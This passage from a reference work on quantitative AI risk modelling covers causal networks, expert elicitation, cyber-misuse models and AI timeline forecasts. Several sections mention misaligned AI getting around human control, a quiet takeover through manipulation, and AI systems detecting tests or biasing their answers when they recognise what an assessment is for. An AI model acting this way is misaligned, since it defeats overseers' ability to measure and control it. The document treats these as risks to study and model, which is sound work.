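To turn such a map into software, the modeller makes each disputed hypothesis a variable and draws an arrow from it to every variable that depends on it. For instance, whether an AI system acts like an agent affects whether it would try to design a successor. Whether it could succeed is a separate variable, and both affect the chance of a very fast takeoff, which affects the chance of a catastrophe. The modeller can express simple conditions with AND, OR and NOT. Experts or users then supply probabilities, and the program estimates the chance of a catastrophe from many random runs, as in an agent-based model.

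The team built the map and a first version of the software, which could accept probabilities, but left most of the work of collecting those probabilities for later. The original MTAIR model is therefore mainly a guide to what people disagree about.

People familiar with the project have also disagreed about whether it is a Bayesian network. In an online discussion, one of its developers said the team had avoided large Bayesian networks because they need too many numbers from experts, force continuous quantities into a few categories, and require firm assumptions about which variables are independent. The team instead used Analytica, a program that can link variables with formulas. Another participant replied that once the map has conditional probabilities, it is a Bayesian network.

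The second view is right under the definition used in this reference. The map has no loops, and once it is complete, each variable depends only on the variables pointing to it. Variables don't have to be limited to a few categories, and formulas can replace tables. But the developer has a practical point, because Analytica mostly calculates forwards. It can't easily use a later event, such as a near-disaster in 2030, to revise an earlier estimate of how hard AI is to control. Making that kind of revision is one of the main uses of a Bayesian network.

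MTAIR is less clearly a *causal* network, because its arrows show which beliefs inform which others, and only some of them stand for causes. For example, evidence from human evolution may change someone's forecast of machine intelligence without causing machine intelligence. You therefore can't find the effect of a policy simply by deleting arrows.

### Adding the disagreement between experts

Members of the project later built a smaller, quantitative model based on Carlsmith's six premises, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Open Philanthropy had asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities, although a few were reluctant to accept how he divided up the problem. The median reviewer's answers imply a 9.15% chance of catastrophe, but answers varied enormously between reviewers.

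The model represents this variation by replacing the single number for each premise with a bell curve fitted to the reviewers' answers, on a scale that keeps every value between 0 and 100%. The program then repeatedly draws one value per premise and multiplies the six, which produces a distribution of possible final answers. Half of them are below 1%, about a tenth are above 15% (17% in another of the model's charts), and about a twentieth are above 27%.

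As the model's probability curves widen to reflect more uncertainty, the median risk falls from Carlsmith's own 5% to about 0.75%. Froolow, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, had concluded from a similar calculation that the risk is lower than people think. The model's builders call this apparent reduction in risk an illusion.

For example, if six premises each have a probability of 50%, their product is 1.6%. Now suppose you are unsure about each premise, and its probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each is still 50%, but the median product drops to 0.07%, because a typical draw includes several 10%s. The average product stays at 1.6% because some draws are much higher, including one in 64 that gives a risk of 53%. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the average. If the argument is instead that humanity survives only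 if six things go right, the same uncertainty raises the median risk.

The average stays put only if the answers to the six questions are unrelated. For two uncertain quantities x and y, the rule is

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the average and cov, the covariance, is positive if x and y tend to be high together. If half the experts said 90% to all six questions and the other half said 10% to all six, their average final answer would be 27%, not 1.6%.

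The model leaves out covariance between the questions, although its builders think the covariance is probably not zero. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, answers were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of questions, so people who were alarmed about one premise tended to be alarmed about others. Leaving out this correlation probably helps explain why half of the model's simulated answers are below 1%, while the reviewers' median is 9.15%. I trust the reviewers' answers more than the fitted curve.

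Users can also give weight to considerations outside the chain, such as the poor record of long-range technology forecasts or the way humans displaced other species. These have no agreed numbers, so users have to choose both the estimates and the weights. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested giving the outside considerations as much weight as Carlsmith's argument, which is more than the default. They also found that the trillion-dollar damage in premise 4 fit some scenarios poorly, such as a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure.

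### Means, motive and opportunity

Pilditch's *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* replaces the chain with a network of 11 yes-or-no variables. It borrows its structure from criminal cases. A misaligned AGI causes a catastrophe only if it exists and has the means (enough power), the motive (misaligned goals) and the opportunity (a way around human control). Five variables have no causes in the network:

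| Starting variable | Probability in 2070 |
|---|---|
| The resources to build AGI are available and affordable | 65% |
| Someone has a workable design for AGI | 65% |
| Users cannot recognise the AGI's dangerous features | 50% |
| Users do not understand the wider system they put it into | 40% |
| That system gives an AGI the means to cause a catastrophe | 20% |

In the network's probability tables, the AGI has a 60% chance of having misaligned goals if there is a workable design, or 80% if users also do not understand the wider system. The chances that it can get around human control are the same. The probability that people have a strong incentive to build and deploy it is 80% if they can't see the dangers, but 1% if they can see that it is both misaligned and uncontrollable. If all the other conditions hold, the probability of a catastrophe is 95% with that incentive and 10% without it.

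For each year, the program draws 10,000 sets of probabilities from ranges around these values and runs the network on each set.

| | By 2043 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | 5.6% | 31.6% | 58.1% |
| Misaligned AGI causes a catastrophe | | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| The same, assuming that AGI exists | | 5.3% | 11.2% |

The ranges are wide. The 1.7% figure, for example, has a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points. Each year's calculation is also separate, so assuming that AGI exists in 2070 does not specify whether it arrived that year or decades earlier.

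Multiplying out the central values for 2070 by hand gives a 1.6% probability of catastrophe. Multiplying the overall probabilities of the catastrophe's direct causes, as if they were independent, gives about 0.5%. This second result is lower mainly because misaligned goals, escape from control, power and the existence of AGI all require a workable design, so that calculation counts the 65% probability of such a design four times.

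Researchers can also use the network to compare policies. If users could always recognise dangerous features, the risk in 2070 would fall to 0.2%, and if they never could, it would rise to 2.9%. This difference would be a strong argument for better safety testing if the 1% in the incentive table were well founded. But Pilditch calls the incentive figures speculative, and a race between developers might lead someone to deploy a system despite knowing it is dangerous.

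Much of the difference between Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate and Pilditch's 1.7% comes from the inputs rather than the structure of the network. Carlsmith's 65% is the probability that APS systems are possible and affordable. Pilditch gives 65% to affordability and another 65% to a workable design, with no arrow between them, so the chance of having both is only 42%. If the two always occurred together, the risk would be 2.4%. Doubling the 20% probability of a vulnerable system would also double the risk, and Pilditch particularly recommends further research on that number.

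Pilditch's introductory example has a similar problem. It assigns a 30% probability to AGI being feasible and an 80% probability to someone building it if it is, for a total of 24%. Adding a variable for incentives reduces the total to 17%, which Pilditch presents as correcting an overestimate. But the new numbers imply only a 56% probability that someone builds AGI if it is feasible, which contradicts the original 80%. The extra variable exposes this contradiction but can't show which figure is wrong.

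### Graphs that give early warning

A causal graph can be useful without any probabilities. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes using one to find early signs of major advances in AI, called canaries after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Researchers first ask experts for milestones on the way to some event. The experts then draw arrows between the milestones to show which ones make others possible. The canaries are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that later progress has to pass through.

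Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate this with AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. The milestones come from interviews with 25 experts, from fields such as computer science and neuroscience, about what current machine learning could not do. Asking about current limitations is sensible because machine-learning researchers know these much better than they know how to reach human-level AI.

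Their graph has three candidate canaries. The first is the ability to represent the separate parts of an input abstractly, which they think underlies grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation. The second is flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise old interpretations. The third is the ability to use concepts that are not directly visible in a scene, such as someone's intentions.

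Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, so the graph illustrates the method but doesn't really test it. They suggest checking such graphs against later progress, which may be hard with milestones this vague. AI has become far better at mathematics since 2021, but that confirms the first arrow only if people agree that the underlying ability came first.

The method could also direct attention to the wrong research if the graph is wrong, or help developers find the quickest route to more powerful AI if it is right. Cremer and Whittlestone think the benefits outweigh these risks, and would rather monitor a few false canaries than miss a real one. A canary is also useful only if it appears early enough before the event for people to act, which their graph can't show because it has no dates.

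### Extracting networks from written arguments

Building these models by hand takes a long time. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, uses language models to speed it up. The system, AMTAIR, works in two main stages:

1. A language model reads a document and writes out its claims as an indented outline, which shows which claims support which others. A person can check this structure before there are any numbers in it.
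2. The program turns the outline into a list of questions about the probability of each claim, given its direct causes. A language model answers them from the text, and the program builds a Bayesian network from the answers.

The first test case is a textbook example about whether rain or a sprinkler has made the grass wet. It has only three variables and known probabilities, so mistakes are easy to spot. The second, Carlsmith's argument, is much harder. Carlsmith gives the probability that humanity loses power if AI systems have already done great damage, but not the probability if they haven't. A complete probability table includes both, so someone has to supply the missing number or assume that it is zero.

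Meyer also compares automatically extracted networks with ones people extracted by hand. Scoring the system this way is difficult because two careful readers can draw different networks from the same text without either being wrong.

The thesis itself contains a good example of how an argument can change as it passes from one document to another. It gives two sets of premises for Carlsmith's argument, one in the main text, which Meyer attributes to the MTAIR model, and one in the footnotes. Neither matches the values in Carlsmith's report:

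| Version | Probabilities of the six premises, in order | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's report | 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40%, 95% | 5.1% |
| Meyer, main text | 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50%, 65% | 6.4% |
| Meyer, footnotes | 65%, 40%, 70%, 65%, 40%, 95% | 4.5% |

Meyer notes that Carlsmith's paper exists in several versions, and puts the total at about 5%. The footnotes come close to that total even though they omit the premise about incentives and add one about deploying misaligned systems. An extraction can therefore get the final probability almost right and still misstate the argument, so checking one requires comparing it with the original premise by premise.

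## Where do the probabilities in a causal network come from?

Written arguments rarely contain all the probabilities that a causal network needs, so modellers must get most of them from data or experts. Both are scarce for AI risks. Modellers usually ask as few questions as possible, fill the gaps with expert judgement, and record where each number came from.

### Shrinking the probability tables

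A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no causes needs 2^k probabilities, one for each combination of causes. With ten causes, it needs 1,024. An expert who spent a minute on each would need about 17 hours for a single variable, and would have to judge many combinations that nobody has ever seen.

The most common shortcut is a formula called the noisy-OR. It assumes that each cause, when present, has some probability of producing the effect by itself. The effect then fails to happen only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

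P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for the causes that are present. The infection rule in the epidemic model described earlier is a noisy-OR in which every infected neighbour has the same probability, α.

No list of causes is complete, so Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, recommends adding a base rate for everything that isn't on the list. A variable then needs one number for each listed cause, plus one for the base rate.

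| Number of causes | Full table | Noisy-OR with a base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |

Henrion tried this on a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root disorders in apple trees. A plant pathologist estimated that a tree has a 10% chance of growing late in the season with none of the listed causes, 60% after a warm autumn alone, and 80% after late pruning alone. The last two figures include the 10% base rate, so the formula divides by 0.9 to avoid counting it twice. It gives 1 − (0.4 × 0.2) / 0.9, or 91%, for a warm autumn and late pruning together, close to the pathologist's direct estimate of 90%. For a symptom with several levels of severity, a version of the same shortcut reduced the number of estimates required from 54 to 10, and the results were again close to the expert's own.

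The noisy-OR assumes that a cause's chance of producing the effect does not depend on which other causes are present. This often fails for AI risks. A stolen AI model may be harmless to a thief without the chips to run it, and the chips are harmless without the model. Each would get a probability of zero, so the noisy-OR would give zero for the two together, even if a thief with both could do harm. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* reports that causes seldom act independently in practice. It proposes that experts instead weight the causes by strength and judge only the combinations that naturally go together, which also keeps the number of questions proportional to the number of causes.

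### Following one number through a cyber-risk model

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators published nine models of how AI could increase the damage from cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe the models, each of which covers one kind of attacker, target and method. A companion paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, sets out the general approach. Every model calculates

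expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The modellers assume that an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so they calculate its probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. They take the steps from a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, and leave out any step whose failure would not ruin the attack. Experts estimate the probability of completing each step, given that the previous one succeeded.

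In the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, one part of the damage is the ransom. This number reaches the final result in five stages:

1. The modellers estimate a baseline from a time when attackers made little use of AI, using police reports, security companies' data and case studies. According to the briefing sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000.
2. They choose a benchmark to represent AI capability. One candidate, Cybench, contains 40 hacking puzzles, and the other, BountyBench, contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They select five tasks of increasing difficulty.
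3. Nine cybersecurity experts look at each task and imagine attackers whose AI can solve it and everything easier. They give a best guess for the ransom, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.
4. A program fits a curve to each expert's answers. For probabilities it uses a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For amounts it uses a stretched version whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If one expert's curve ran from $200,000 to $2.2 million and peaked at $600,000 (invented figures), its average would be $800,000.
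5. The program picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to get a distribution of total damage, a procedure called Monte Carlo sampling.

When each run takes all its probabilities from one expert, an alarmed expert's high answers stay together. The model built from the reviews of Carlsmith's report left out this correlation between an expert's answers.

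The procedure takes a lot of work from experts. The ransomware model has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to supply about 50 sets of estimates with reasons, although the modellers skipped factors that were already near certain. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, of whom nine took part, and they covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated AI's effect by simulating five invented experts, and one human checked the estimates for implausible values.

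### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It rose further when attackers had a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from additional attackers in some scenarios, and from attacks being more likely to succeed or more damaging in others. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

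In the two remaining scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The language model's explanation was that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. Murray and colleagues also point to the shape of its estimates. The baseline curves often had a long tail of very large losses, while the language model's ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetric. In the invented ransom example, narrowing the range to between $400,000 and $900,000 while keeping the peak at $600,000 would cut the average from $800,000 to about $617,000. Estimated damage can therefore fall even if the typical attack is judged no less harmful.

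Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The comparison between scenarios is also weaker than it looks, because it mostly compares answers from the same language model.

A simpler method would be to show experts an AI system and ask them to estimate the total annual damage. Narrow questions about each step are easier to answer and show where the experts disagree. But the multiplication formula leaves out feedback that an expert might take into account. A profitable kind of attack attracts more criminals, and growing losses make companies spend more on defence, whereas the nine models hold defences fixed. Asking the same experts both ways would show how much the total depends on the formula.

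### Networks that set a threshold

AI companies' safety policies typically name a dangerous capability that would trigger extra precautions, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to an attacker. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues object that such wording is vague, often lacks a baseline for comparison, and treats risk as a yes-or-no matter. They propose using a Bayesian network to set the threshold instead.

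The last variable in such a network would be the threshold, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. Its causes would include what the AI can do, how attackers behave, how well defences work and who has access to the AI. When new evidence arrives, the network updates the probability of each state, and a high enough probability of "intolerable" could lead to an audit or a pause in deployment.

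Expert opinion enters the network as if it were a small set of data. Suppose an expert thinks a certain kind of attack succeeds 20% of the time, and the modeller gives this opinion the weight of ten observed attacks. The opinion then counts as two successes in ten attacks. If investigators later record 12 successes in 30 real attacks, the combined estimate is 14 out of 40, or 35%. A more confident expert's opinion would get more weight, so moving the estimate would take more data.

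The SaferAI models follow one type of attack in detail and express the result as a sum of money. The threshold network would combine many influences to estimate the probability that a threshold has been crossed. It would include defences as variables, so a regulator could use it to find which defence reduces the risk most. It could also be used to infer the likely causes of an incident, whereas the SaferAI networks lack the probabilities needed for many such inferences.

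It is much further from practical use, though. The worked example, on AI-assisted phishing, identifies variables and possible sources of evidence but doesn't supply a full set of probabilities. Replacing "meaningful" with "intolerable" is also still vague unless somebody defines "intolerable". Henrion's apple network, for example, defined "permanent damage" as 60% less fruit this year and 15% less in every later year. An AI network would need definitions as concrete as these, and a decision about how probable an "intolerable" outcome has to be before anyone acts. Jackson and colleagues accept that society has to decide how much risk is too much, and that statistics can't settle it.

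### Problems raised by 22 experts

Several people who worked on the two approaches later joined a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the review by Jackson and colleagues cited earlier, draws on the workshop's discussions.

One problem is correlation between parameters. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, or 10 pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten. Most current models assume no correlation, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others too. The SaferAI models capture part of this, because a higher benchmark score raises the estimates for many steps at once. To capture the rest, experts would have to estimate still more numbers, and they may do this so badly that the correction makes the model less accurate, which is a practical argument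 for small models.

Suitable experts are also rare, because they need to know both the field in question and what AI can do in it. Some participants suggested using superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions. It is unclear whether they can judge something as technical as how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack.

The participants also had doubts about benchmarks. A benchmark can show that an AI system has a capability, but not how often criminals will use it or how much harm they will do. Developers can optimise for the test or report only good results, and some AI systems can detect when they are being tested. Scores also stop being informative once the best systems solve nearly every task. SaferAI's two benchmarks contain no tasks on deceiving people, so experts had to judge that skill from performance on technical puzzles.

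### Language models as experts

If human experts are scarce and slow, language models are the obvious substitute. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tests the Delphi method, the multi-round survey described earlier, with five simulated experts, which are all the same language model given different job descriptions.

In one test, researchers gave the panel several AI systems' scores on a cybersecurity benchmark and had it predict a score they had removed. On three benchmarks, predictions by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at between 0.91 and 0.98 and were off by five or six percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. The panel's accuracy collapsed when the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, so its predictions had depended on knowledge about them and not just on patterns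 in the numbers.

These results are good, but filling a gap in a list of scores is easier than estimating how many criminals will take up a new kind of attack, and the language models did worse on questions of that kind. In the SaferAI ransomware model, Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of numbers and amounts were up to 70% lower. Because the ransomware model multiplies its factors, these gaps compound, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The experts' estimates aren't necessarily right, though. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

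Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study with their own panels of simulated experts, whose ransom estimates were oddly low. The written reasons showed that four of the five experts in each panel had multiplied the $550,000 by the 30% of victims who pay, and so started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid by those who pay. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Rerunning a human panel to fix one ambiguous question would have taken weeks.

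A simulated panel is much less varied than it appears. In the first round, different personas on the same language model disagreed by 2.4 percentage points, and the same persona on different language models disagreed by 4.8. After the panel saw a summary of its answers, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4. The close agreement among personas in the second round is therefore weak evidence of certainty, and disagreement between language models is a better guide. Even that may understate the uncertainty, because the models' training data overlaps heavily.

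Using a language model to estimate the risks of AI is also circular, because a model that misjudges what AI systems can do will build that mistake into its estimate. The mistake may be hardest to spot for new capabilities that are missing from its training data. Jackson and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that more capable systems may recognise what an assessment is for and give biased answers. A company that used its own model to estimate that model's risks would have both problems. Using several companies' models and checking a sample of answers against human experts and measured results would help, but only for the kinds of question that someone can check. For now, language models seem most useful for drafting estimates and finding badly worded questions.

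### Testing a forecast of something that has not happened

An insurer can check a flood model against a century of floods, but a model of AI catastrophe has no such record, and a period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk. Suppose one network puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The first gives a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second gives 99%. Ten such years would favour the second network by a factor of only 1.1, although the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

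Smaller incidents are more common, so a modeller could backtest a model of them by giving it only data from before a certain date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. SaferAI had not done this when it published its models. The main obstacle is poor records. Sources disagree widely about the damage from cyberattacks, victims often don't report them, and databases rarely record whether the attacker used AI. As AI becomes a normal tool for criminals, it will also get harder to find attacks made without AI for comparison. Even a model that forecasts ordinary losses well could be wrong about the rare, enormous ones.

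Controlled trials can test single links in a network. Researchers give some novices access to an AI system, give others none, and compare how many complete a task. If experts estimated that AI doubles the success rate at one step but the trial shows no difference, the modeller knows which number to change. However, trials can only test existing AI systems.

Sensitivity analysis shows which errors matter, without showing whether there are any. Henrion gives a simple rule for reasoning from cause to effect: an error in the probability of a cause X changes the probability of its effect Y by the size of the error multiplied by

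P(Y | X) − P(Y | not X)

In the investment example from the start of this reference, this difference is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. An error of ten percentage points in the probability of investment therefore shifts the probability of transformative AI by only four points. These differences multiply along a chain of causes, so the error shrinks with each step.

Reasoning from evidence back to a cause can instead magnify errors in the inputs. Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure that an AI system has a dangerous capability, and then a test finds nothing. The test correctly finds nothing in 95% of systems without the capability. If it misses the capability 2.5% of the time, the evaluator should now be 33% sure that the system has it. If it misses 10% of the time, the answer is 67%. These numbers are Henrion's, from a question about frost damage. A 7.5-point error in one input changes the conclusion by more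 than 33 points. This happens when strong evidence conflicts, which is when people most want a network's help.

Errors in quantities can distort a forecast more than errors in probabilities, because quantities have no upper limit. In the SaferAI models, if the estimated number of attackers is three times too high, so is the estimated total damage. Murray and colleagues found that all four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would still leave the total uncertain.

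Another test is whether the ranking of the variables is stable. A standard way to rank them is by Shapley values, which divide a total change fairly among the factors that produced it. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, the risk rises eightfold. On a logarithmic scale, a third of this increase comes from the number of attackers and two thirds from their success rate. If a second panel gives different numbers but the same ranking, the model is at least coherent, though both panels could share the same mistake. In the SaferAI results, the ranking changes between scenarios and between the AI of 2025 and a hypothetical stronger AI, so a defender should not apply a ranking from one scenario to another.

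### Helping a decision without getting the number right

The best defence of these networks is that many decisions don't need an accurate estimate of total damage. Two models might estimate annual damage at $100 million and $1 billion but still rank protections A, B and C in the same order by how much damage they prevent. Jackson and colleagues regard such agreement as a good sign. The rankings can match because a measure that halves the chance of success at one step halves the damage however many attackers there are, so an error in the number of attackers doesn't affect the ranking.

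Henrion's apple network is a small example of a model improving a decision. It contained only the pathologist's own estimates, but it combined them more consistently than he had. The value it calculated for treating some typical trees with fungicide was lower than his. After going through how the network reached that value, he concluded that he had been overestimating the benefit and changed his mind.

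A ranking can still be wrong if the model leaves out how people respond, for instance if attackers switch to another method once a company blocks the first. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best protection is worth buying. A protection that costs $100 million a year and halves the damage is worth buying if the damage would otherwise be $1 billion a year, but not if it would be $100 million.

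The defence also fails for thresholds, which depend on the absolute level of risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest that different uses need different standards of evidence, and that thresholds need cautious upper estimates. The SaferAI models are closer to a lower estimate of total cyber risk, because their nine scenarios leave out many other kinds of attack. The models can help a company choose which weakness to fix first, but a low total would be a poor reason to declare an AI system safe to release.

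## How can each method represent AI speeding up AI research?

The cyber-risk models hold AI's abilities fixed while they calculate a year's damage, and participants in the 2026 workshop complained that AI risk models in general are static. The biggest omission in a static model is the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI. An agent-based model can include this loop quite naturally, while a causal network needs a workaround. The best-known current forecasts use aggregate models instead of either.

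### One copy of the network for every year

The product rule stops working if the loop is drawn as an arrow from Capability to Research speed and another one back. Suppose each variable is either high or low and has a 90% chance of matching the other. Multiplying the tables gives 81% for both being high, 81% for both being low and 1% for each mismatch, which adds up to 164%.

The modeller can solve this by giving each variable a date, as with investment and adoption at the start of this reference. A network that repeats the same variables at every time step, with no arrows pointing back in time, is called a dynamic Bayesian network. The extra variables don't necessarily require estimating more numbers, because the modeller can use the same probability table every year.

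This small example uses invented numbers. Each year has one variable with three possible states: low automation of AI research, high automation, and transformative AI. The world starts with low automation. Each year, it has a 0.3 probability of moving to high automation if automation is low, and a 0.5 probability of moving to transformative AI if automation is high. The second probability is larger because automated research is faster.

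| | Low automation | High automation | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one year | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| After two years | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| After three years | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last figure is the 0.15 from the year before plus half of 0.36. If automation brought no speed-up and both steps had a chance of 0.3, the probability of transformative AI after three years would be about 0.22. After ten years, the probability is 0.93 with the speed-up and 0.85 without it. In this example, the loop affects when transformative AI arrives much more than whether it arrives within a decade.

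Forecasters can also update the network with new information. If automation turns out to be high after one year, the probability of transformative AI by year three rises from 0.33 to 0.75. If governments instead keep automation low for the first year, the probability falls to 0.15.

The length of a time step affects the forecast. With yearly steps, the world can't pass through both stages in the same year. Spreading the same yearly chances over quarters removes this restriction and raises the three-year probability from 0.33 to 0.40. A modeller who expects the loop to run in months therefore needs short steps. The chances in the table also don't depend on how long the world has been in its current state, so a world that reached high automation yesterday is as likely to move on as one that has been there for five years. Adding more states would fix this, but the modeller would have to estimate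 more numbers.

### Rival labs that speed themselves up

In an agent-based model, each lab would have its own AI, computing power and staff, which would determine how fast it does research. At each step, the lab would use the AI it had improved in the previous step. Rivals could copy its methods, hire its staff, or respond to its lead by cutting safety work.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives an equation that could serve as the core of such a model:

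pace of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the lab's capability, from 0 when AI can automate coding to 1 when it surpasses top human experts. K is the lab's computing power, and x is the share it spends on capability research. The exponent ε is 0.5, so halving that share slows progress to 71% of its previous pace. AI's effect on AI research is represented by φ(F), the productivity of a research model with capability F. At the end of the period, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. Computing power also doubles every six months, and a lab that spends half of it on capability research goes from F = 0 to F = 1 in 18 months.

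If φ rises by a constant percentage for each unit of capability (an assumption added here), the same progress would take about 30 months without the feedback loop.

Suppose two labs follow this equation with equal computing power, but one starts a month late. The leader finishes after 18 months and the follower only 11 days later, because by then either lab can do a month's worth of early research in 11 days. The follower is catching up in time, but the gap in capability grows more than eightfold, from 1.3% to 11% of the total progress needed to finish. If the follower reacts at the start by spending 60% of its computing power on capability research instead of 50%, it finishes more than two weeks before the leader. The leader would presumably react too, and a simulation is a good way to work out how their reactions would play out.

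Published work contains parts of this model. The race simulations described earlier include many developers, but unsafe work proceeds at the same fixed speed however advanced a developer's AI becomes. Gan's paper includes the feedback loop but models only one lab and represents its rival only as a deadline. His three-lab race adds competitors but solves for an equilibrium, so it doesn't track how labs copy and react to each other over time.

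The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes both AI speeding up AI research and how labs react to events, but as a story. Three American labs use their own AI to speed up their research. One of them, NeuroMorph, raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 4% to 9% after its AI causes four deaths in a hospital. It falls further behind the leader and eventually merges with the third lab. Reactions like these would be sensible rules for an agent-based simulation, which could then show how often they lead to a merger.

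*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a causal loop diagram of two nations competing over AI, each trying to build up its own chips, electricity, water and skilled workers while degrading the other's. This type of diagram can contain loops because it has no probability tables to multiply. The paper leaves the simulation to later work.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is the most detailed of the current forecasting models discussed here. Its central quantity is effective compute:

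effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

A lab with software twice as efficient gets the same capability from half the computing power. More effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) produces better AI, which does more of the coding and gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Software efficiency then grows faster, which raises effective compute further. The main inputs are trends in computing power and human staff, how much AI currently speeds up programmers, and how fast research taste improves.

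The forecasts concern three milestones:

- Automated Coder: the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI beats top human experts at virtually every mental task.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project also published a simple version for the first milestone. It assumes that the speed-up in coding, minus 1, grows exponentially:

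months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((u* − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's speed-up, u* is the speed-up that counts as full automation, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, put these at 2, 20 and 5. Changing one input at a time shows how much the date depends on them:

| Inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median estimates | May 2028 |
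| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | November 2027 |
| Full automation needs a speed-up of 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Today's speed-up is only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | April 2030 |

The full model can also set the date of this milestone from the length of coding tasks AI can complete or from the leading AI company's revenue. In August, all three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust.

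Their forecasts have nevertheless moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did. By April, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

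Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a probability below 4% for a speed-up that large by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure and compared the result with several simpler extrapolations.

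| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

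All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Keeping only the runs that match new evidence is a legitimate way to update, and works much like entering an observation in a Bayesian network. But it assumes that the model is right and that something unlikely happened. When the model gave an observation a probability below 4%, that is also a reason to doubt the model. If we had thought there was a 10% chance that the model's structure was badly wrong, and that a wrong structure would make such a speed-up 30% likely (both numbers are invented), seeing the speed-up would raise the chance that the structure is wrong to 45%. Lifland and colleagues look for faults in the model but reach no firm conclusion.

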